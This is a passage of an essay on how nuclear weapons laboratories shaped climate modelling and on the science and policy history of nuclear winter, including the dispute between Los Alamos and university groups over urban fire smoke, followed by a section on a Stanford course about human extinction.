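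Leith's career shows that skills moved from weapons research to climate science, but the models that lasted came from elsewhere. In *History of climate modeling* (2011), Edwards draws a family tree of atmospheric models. Its main early American branches begin at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), NCAR, and Smagorinsky's group, which became the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL). UCLA shared its code especially freely. One of its graduates took a model to the RAND Corporation in about 1970 and used it in studies for the Defense Department. NASA and the US Navy adopted other versions, and one eventually reached Livermore, where a weapons laboratory was now borrowing from a university. Leith's model has no comparable line of descendants, although researchers used MacCracken's simplified version until the mid-1980s.

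Warren Washington, who built NCAR's first model with Akira Kasahara from 1964, told Edwards in 1998 that he thought Leith had "influenced some other work, especially the NCAR work," in a passage that Hamilton quotes. Leith's films showed Washington that finite differences could produce a realistic atmosphere, and they helped persuade NCAR to buy similar display equipment. In the summers of 1965 and 1966, while NCAR was waiting for a new computer, Leith invited Washington to run its model on Livermore's machine, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of Warren Washington* (1998).

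The design of NCAR's model owed less to Leith. He had used air pressure to mark height, which made it hard to include mountains. Washington and Kasahara went back to Richardson's book and used actual height. For their numerical methods they drew on the Courant Institute in New York, especially the mathematician Peter Lax. This link to weapons research is less visible but possibly more important. Lax had begun some of his work on fluid flow at Los Alamos, where Richtmyer's viscosity method had let computers handle shocks without tracking them separately. Richtmyer wrote the standard textbook on such methods and later spent a couple of years at NCAR.

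Edwards was right to claim in 2012 that nuclear weapons research and climate science used similar methods. Morgan and Archer (2021), in *On the origins of Lagrangian hydrodynamic methods*, find that the schemes Los Alamos researchers devised for shocks between 1943 and 1948 all used finite differences on staggered grids, which hold some quantities at one set of points and the rest at points in between. Leith's atmospheric model also used a staggered grid. But both fields had access to Richardson's book and the Göttingen rule on time steps, so much of the similarity comes from these shared sources. The best evidence that atmospheric modelers borrowed from the weapons laboratories concerns techniques for keeping a simulation stable, such as Lax's methods and probably Smagorinsky's viscosity.

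Von Neumann's influence on institutions is easier to establish. In 1955, Phillips simulated a month of an idealised atmosphere and produced a plausible jet stream. Von Neumann called a conference to publicise the work and pressed the Weather Bureau to set up a permanent group. In the American Institute of Physics' *Joseph Smagorinsky*, Smagorinsky credits his laboratory's existence to Phillips's work and von Neumann's urging. Von Neumann's standing in Washington may have made this happen much sooner.

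Sweden and Japan suggest how atmospheric modelling might have developed without weapons laboratories. Forecasters in Stockholm began regular computer forecasts in December 1954, five months before the Americans, on a Swedish computer. However, they used the same simple type of model that Charney's group had tried on ENIAC, so their work was not independent of Princeton. Syukuro Manabe at GFDL, Akio Arakawa at UCLA and Kasahara at NCAR had all trained at the University of Tokyo, but did their best-known modelling in the United States. Meteorologists could evidently learn to model the atmosphere without a weapons programme, but they needed large computers and steady funding, which American military spending made easier to find in the 1950s.

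### The laboratories after the Cold War

Livermore returned to the centre of climate modelling through the international model comparison that its researchers now run. Groups around the world carry out the same simulations with their own models. When the results differ, scientists can look for the cause, for example in how each model treats clouds. Edwards argued in 2011 that such comparisons were making climate modelling more standardised, with parts that fit together more easily. The US Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories, has also developed its own climate model, the Energy Exascale Earth System Model, for its largest supercomputers.

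According to the press release for Edwards's 2012 essay, institutional self-interest played a part in the laboratories' turn to climate. The laboratories had costly computers and expert staff, and the end of the Cold War had weakened the case for both. Leith reasoned similarly in 1958, when a test ban seemed likely. Self-interest is a poor reason to distrust the laboratories' models, because rival groups can check them through model comparisons. But it makes the laboratories' contribution harder to measure, since the government could have given the same money and machines to GFDL or NCAR.

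## Nuclear winter and the study of global catastrophe

In the 1980s climate scientists began to simulate the effects of nuclear war. They studied a chain of events that starts with the targets. A nuclear explosion gives off a pulse of heat that can ignite materials kilometres away, and its blast wave wrecks buildings and starts more fires. If a city contains enough fuel, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose rising column of hot air carries smoke upward. The smoke contains soot, black carbon particles that absorb sunlight. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, follows this chain from the choice of targets to the effects on society.

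How long smoke stays in the atmosphere depends largely on how high it rises. Rain and contact with the ground remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere it can last for years, as scientists could expect from their work on fallout. Sunlight can also lift soot higher by heating the dark particles, which warm the air around them and make it rise. Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, simulated soot released at roughly the cruising height of airliners. It rose to near the top of the stratosphere, and the amount in the air took about six years to fall to 37 percent of its starting value, compared with one year for particles from a typical volcanic eruption.

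Beneath the soot, the land cools quickly and the sea more slowly. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls, and the frost-free season gets shorter. Some crops fail to ripen, even in countries that took no part in the war.

Only 5 million tonnes of soot, spread evenly around the Earth, would remove about 8 percent of the direct beam from an overhead sun. Dividing that mass, 5 × 10^12 grams, by the Earth's area of 5.1 × 10^14 square metres gives about 0.0098 grams above each square metre. Robock and colleagues assumed that a gram of soot blocks as much light as an opaque screen of 9 square metres, partly by absorbing it and partly by scattering it. Multiplying 0.0098 by 9 gives an optical depth, τ, of about 0.09. The share of the beam that gets through is e^(−τ), or about 92 percent.

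In *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (2007), Robock, Oman and Stenchikov assumed that the 150 million tonnes would be a mixture of soot, other smoke and dust that blocks only 5.5 square metres of sunlight per gram. The optical depth is then about 1.6, and 20 percent of direct sunlight gets through, compared with about 7 percent for pure soot. The ground would lose less light than these figures suggest, because some of the scattered light still reaches it.

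### Studies in the 1980s

Paul Crutzen and John Birks started this research in 1982 with an article in the Swedish journal *Ambio*. They considered wars of 5,750 and 10,000 megatons (a megaton is the force of a million tons of TNT) and forest fires that burned for two months. Without running a climate model, they estimated that 200 to 400 million tonnes of particles would hang over half the northern hemisphere and cut summer sunlight at noon by a factor of 2 to 150.

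The phrase "nuclear winter" comes from a 1983 paper in *Science* by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known as TTAPS after their initials. In Conn's *Nuclear Winter with Alan Robock and Brian Toon* (2016), an interview for the Future of Life Institute, Toon recalls that the group had seen no clear environmental danger in nuclear war until other scientists proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. The proposal made the group think again about dust and smoke. Toon also says that NASA, which employed some of the group, stopped them from presenting their results at a scientific meeting because nobody had reviewed the work thoroughly. Sagan responded by organising a worldwide review.

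TTAPS added smoke from burning cities to the forest-fire smoke that Crutzen and Birks had considered. Their main case, a war of 5,000 megatons, produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke, more than half of it from cities and suburbs. Temperatures on the northern continents fell to about −23 °C. Their model was a single column of air with 60 levels, and they assumed that the smoke spread instantly and evenly over the hemisphere, according to Physics Today in 1985. The model let them calculate in detail how smoke heated each layer of air, but it had no winds to carry warmth inland from the sea, so it probably overestimated the cold.

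Also in 1983, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov in Moscow ran the first general circulation model of a nuclear war. The model had grid cells of 12° by 15° and only two layers of air, a coarser grid than Leith's at Livermore two decades earlier. They too found temperatures far below freezing. In 1985 the US National Research Council estimated that a war of 6,500 megatons would lower temperatures by 10 to 20 °C.

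Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who later tutored Edwards, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986 that the result of a nuclear war would be more like autumn than winter. Toon told Conn that their article was "irrelevant and not very well done", because they had simulated only about 20 days. A simulation that short cannot show how long the cold would last, but Thompson's general circulation model had nine layers and realistic geography, which gave him a better basis than TTAPS for estimating how cold the continents would get at first. Robock, Oman and Stenchikov write that Thompson and Schneider made clear that the effects would still be large, but that some people in policy circles took "nuclear autumn" to mean that the nuclear winter theory was wrong.

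Scientists at the weapons laboratories also contributed to the theory of nuclear winter. In 1986 Robert Malone of Los Alamos and his colleagues, including Toon, showed that sunlight would lift the smoke and keep it in the atmosphere longer. Michael MacCracken, Leith's former student at Livermore, wrote an international assessment of nuclear war's physical effects with Crutzen and Turco.

### The return to the subject in 2007

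Most of these researchers had moved on to other problems by the early 1990s. Toon returned to the subject after a reporter asked him how a war between India and Pakistan would affect the rest of the world. He replied that it probably would not matter much, felt guilty that he had not checked, and spent a year or two of his free time estimating how much smoke such a war would produce.

In *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, Toon, Robock and Turco (2008) estimate the soot from burning cities. They assume that a city contains 11 tonnes of fuel per inhabitant plus 8,000 tonnes per square kilometre, that all of it burns, and that each tonne leaves 16 kilograms of soot in the air after rain has washed some out. In a district with 10,000 people per square kilometre, each square kilometre has about 118,000 tonnes of fuel and produces about 1,900 tonnes of soot. A 15-kiloton bomb like the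 one dropped on Hiroshima would burn 13 square kilometres of such a district, producing about 25,000 tonnes. A hundred such bombs would produce about 2.5 million tonnes, or more in denser cities.

Robock and colleagues put 5 million tonnes of smoke into a NASA general circulation model that included the oceans. They ran three ten-year simulations, each starting from different weather, and compared the average with a 30-year simulation without smoke. The Earth's surface cooled by 1.25 °C on average and precipitation fell by about 10 percent. A decade later, the surface was still half a degree colder. Robock told Conn that this would be the largest climate change in recorded history, though not a nuclear winter, because summer temperatures would stay above freezing.

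With 150 million tonnes of smoke, the cooling reached 7 to 8 °C, compared with about 5 °C at the depth of the last ice age. Precipitation fell by 45 percent. The daily minimum temperature stayed below freezing for more than a year in Iowa and more than two years in Ukraine. Robock, Oman and Stenchikov assumed that the world's entire arsenal of 5,000 megatons would produce roughly this much smoke. A year later, Toon and colleagues calculated 180 million tonnes from a war of only 440 megatons because they assumed 4,400 smaller weapons aimed at cities, which suggests that the choice of targets can matter more than the total explosive force.

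The effects on food are less certain. Robock told Conn that crop models for the main grain regions of the United States and China implied that global food production would fall by 20 to 40 percent for five years after the war between India and Pakistan. He was much less confident about how many people would die as a result. He said a published estimate of one to two billion people starving "sort of waved its hands", because nobody had properly studied how trade, prices and hoarding would respond.

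### The dispute over fires

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos studied a similar war but simulated the fires themselves, using fuel data from an American suburb. Most of the soot stayed below 12 kilometres, about the greatest height that weather systems reach. Only 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes rose higher, less than a twentieth of the amount that Robock and colleagues had assumed, and the effect on surface temperature was statistically insignificant. But according to the National Academies, when the Los Alamos group put 5 million tonnes into the stratosphere of its own climate model, the model cooled by up to 2 °C. The two groups therefore largely agree about the effects of soot in the stratosphere but disagree about how much would get there.

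Both sides rely on doubtful assumptions about fuel. One uses an American suburb as a substitute for the centre of Karachi or Delhi, a poor match because those cities are far more densely populated. Toon's method assumes that everything burns, although the National Academies point out that scientists know little about how rubble burns after a blast. An error in the fuel estimate can affect the height of the soot as well as the amount, because more fuel makes a hotter fire, which can carry smoke higher.

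The historian Andrew Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, attributes the dispute largely to where researchers work. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at Los Alamos and Livermore have generally doubted it. Ross argues that the weapons laboratories benefit from a strategy that keeps the threat of a first strike credible. That threat makes less sense if an attack could ruin the attacker's own harvests. He adds that the laboratory researchers publish without working with the university groups, who learn of the laboratories' studies from conferences and journals.

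Ross gives a good reason to examine the laboratories' assumptions closely, but the laboratories' interests alone do not prove those assumptions wrong. The Los Alamos group published the 2 °C result, which supports its opponents on the climate. Malone and MacCracken also worked for weapons laboratories. Ross accepts that the university researchers were not politically neutral either. They set out to teach the public about the consequences of nuclear war, and many believe their findings weaken the case for a first strike. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory does much of its research for the US military, and its *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) recommends that policymakers consider nuclear winter again and that the government fund sustained research.

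The National Academies committee did not settle the matter. It ran no models of its own and largely avoided saying which studies were more credible. It proposed four war scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and assumed that countries would use about half their weapons. It concluded that scientists can simulate the climate fairly reliably but know much less about urban fires, ecosystems and how societies would react. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is in charge of the weapons laboratories, funded the committee's work. The United Nations has appointed its own scientific panel, whose report Ross expects in 2027. The report will be the organisation's first study of the subject since 1988. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the panel, and the United States abstained.

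### Whether nuclear winter helped to reduce the arsenals

In Stanford's *Q&A with Paul N. Edwards*, an interview from the time of Donald Trump's confrontation with Kim Jong-un over North Korea's missiles, Edwards says that the theory of nuclear winter "played a significant role in the arms reductions of that period". The theory received less attention after the Soviet Union collapsed and the arsenals shrank. Edwards also describes the newer research, but he gives a total of 50 weapons for the war between India and Pakistan, while the study assumed 50 on each side.

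The best evidence for his claim comes from the former Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who said in 2000 that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. Robock and colleagues add that the collapse of the Soviet Union cannot have started the decline in warheads, because their number began to fall steeply five years earlier.

This makes some influence on Gorbachev likely, but does not show how much. He was recalling events more than a decade later, and he also had economic reasons to cut military spending. Ronald Reagan had proposed large cuts in long-range missiles in May 1982, more than a year before the TTAPS paper. Ross writes that Gorbachev took nuclear winter far more seriously than Reagan's administration did, and he presents the arms treaties as one reason scientists lost interest in the subject. Robock and colleagues are inconsistent, writing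 early in their paper that nuclear winter "may have been an important factor" in ending the arms race, but later attributing the end of the arms race to the public debate about nuclear winter. It is fair to call the theory's influence in Moscow "significant", but there is less evidence that it had such influence in Washington.

Gorbachev's remark also supports Edwards's claim in his 2012 abstract that leaders grasped the destructive power of nuclear weapons through climate models. But Edwards goes too far in saying they did so *only* this way. Crutzen and Birks recognised the danger of smoke without a climate model, and governments had already limited testing in 1963, partly because they feared worldwide fallout.

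Edwards also thinks there is a strong argument that any medium or large nuclear war would be illegal. The laws of war require countries to avoid harming neutral states and civilians, and such a war would damage the climate everywhere. He credits the point to discussions with the political scientist Scott Sagan and William Perry, a former US defence secretary. The argument is most convincing for a war between the United States and Russia. For a smaller war, it depends on whether the university groups or Los Alamos is right about the fires.

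### Teaching about human extinction

At Stanford, Edwards made nuclear winter part of a first-year course, Preventing Human Extinction, which he taught with Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine. They expected about 40 students for the first class in 2019 and got almost 100, according to Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord*. The course covered nuclear war, infectious disease, climate change and artificial intelligence, as well as why people find such dangers hard to think about. One reason is that people give more weight to events that come easily to mind. Luby said stories could help people think about the dangers, so the students read fiction as well as research.

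According to the 2020 syllabus for Stanford's *Preventing Human Extinction*, Edwards lectured on nuclear weapons, arms control and environmental limits, while Luby lectured on pandemics, artificial intelligence and cognitive biases. For the lecture on nuclear winter, students read an article by Robock and Toon from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, published the same year as Edwards's own essay there. They also read a list of occasions when nuclear war nearly began by accident.

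Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, gave Edwards and Luby more than $1.5 million to start the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which holds an annual conference and supports student research, much of it on AI safety. In July 2023 the Anchorage Daily News reported that Edwards still considered climate change a bigger threat than rogue AI. He dismissed the idea that AI could take over all the computers needed to end humanity, because there would be "too many humans in the loop" for 20 or 30 years. He did think the rapid release of new models had created an opportunity for work on AI safety.

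Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Global catastrophic risk is broader and covers any event that does very great harm across the world. Nuclear winter clearly belongs in the broader category, but it is harder to say whether it is also an existential risk. Toon and colleagues estimated that the indirect effects of a war between the United States and Russia would probably kill most people. That would fall short of extinction, and their estimate does not show whether the survivors could rebuild.

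Edwards asked a similar question about global warming in a CISAC talk on 30 April 2024, *Is Climate Change an Existential Risk?* According to the abstract, climate change that threatens civilisation is "a genuine possibility within the coming century". He planned to discuss evidence that the climate has already passed some tipping points, and that it may warm more in response to greenhouse gases than the IPCC had estimated. If several tipping points affect one another, the total damage could be greater than studies of each one would suggest. These are reasons to think scientists may be underestimating the danger, but they do not by themselves show that climate change could cause human extinction.

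### Knowledge of events that nobody can test

Edwards has written that climate scientists simulate a second Earth because they have no real one to experiment on. The same reasoning applies to nuclear winter, since nobody can burn a hundred cities as an experiment. One can infer from his work that it also extends to global catastrophes in general, and that knowledge of them will depend on models, on past events that resemble them only in part, and on institutions with a stake in the answer. Edwards's history of climate models and the weapons laboratories provides much of the evidence for this view.

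One objection is that scientists build and test their models on the present climate, so they may be unreliable in extreme conditions. The National Academies raise this concern about clouds in very thick smoke and about marine life after sudden cooling. Errors can also multiply from step to step. Suppose four quantities are each uncertain by a factor of two: the fuel, the share that burns, the soot per tonne and the share that reaches the stratosphere. The soot reaching the stratosphere could then be as little as a sixteenth of the estimate or as much as sixteen times the estimate, although some errors would usually cancel out.

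Scientists can reply by comparing independent models. Robock told Conn that two other groups had put the same 5 million tonnes into different climate models and got basically the same result. The Los Alamos simulation makes the agreement more convincing. Scientists can also test parts of the theory against natural events. The NASA model reproduced the cooling after the eruptions of Laki in 1783 and Katmai in 1912, and how long volcanic particles stay in the stratosphere. Robock measured how much the air cooled under smoke from forest fires. Observers have also found that intense forest fires in Canada and Australia sent smoke directly into the stratosphere.

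This is good evidence for the later steps in the chain, from soot in the stratosphere to a colder surface, but weaker evidence for the earlier ones. Volcanic particles mostly reflect sunlight, so they do not lift themselves as soot does, and a forest contains different fuel from a city. The 1906 San Francisco fire burned a city, but Toon guesses that it produced about 1 percent of the smoke expected from a war between India and Pakistan, too little to noticeably affect the climate. Different climate models can also produce similar results while relying on the same mistaken assumption about how much soot a war would produce.

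Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that, at the launch of the National Academies' review, the committee advised researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. That would correct a weakness in many older studies, which assumed far more warheads than countries now have. But neglecting the extremes altogether would be a mistake, because a small chance of losing most of the world's harvest could matter more than a likely but limited cooling.

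The National Academies recommend a set of model comparisons like those that climate scientists already run, including separate work on fuel, fires and the rise of smoke. For the fires, it would help if the weapons laboratories and the university groups modeled the same city, with the same buildings and weather. Any remaining difference in their soot estimates would then come from their fire models.
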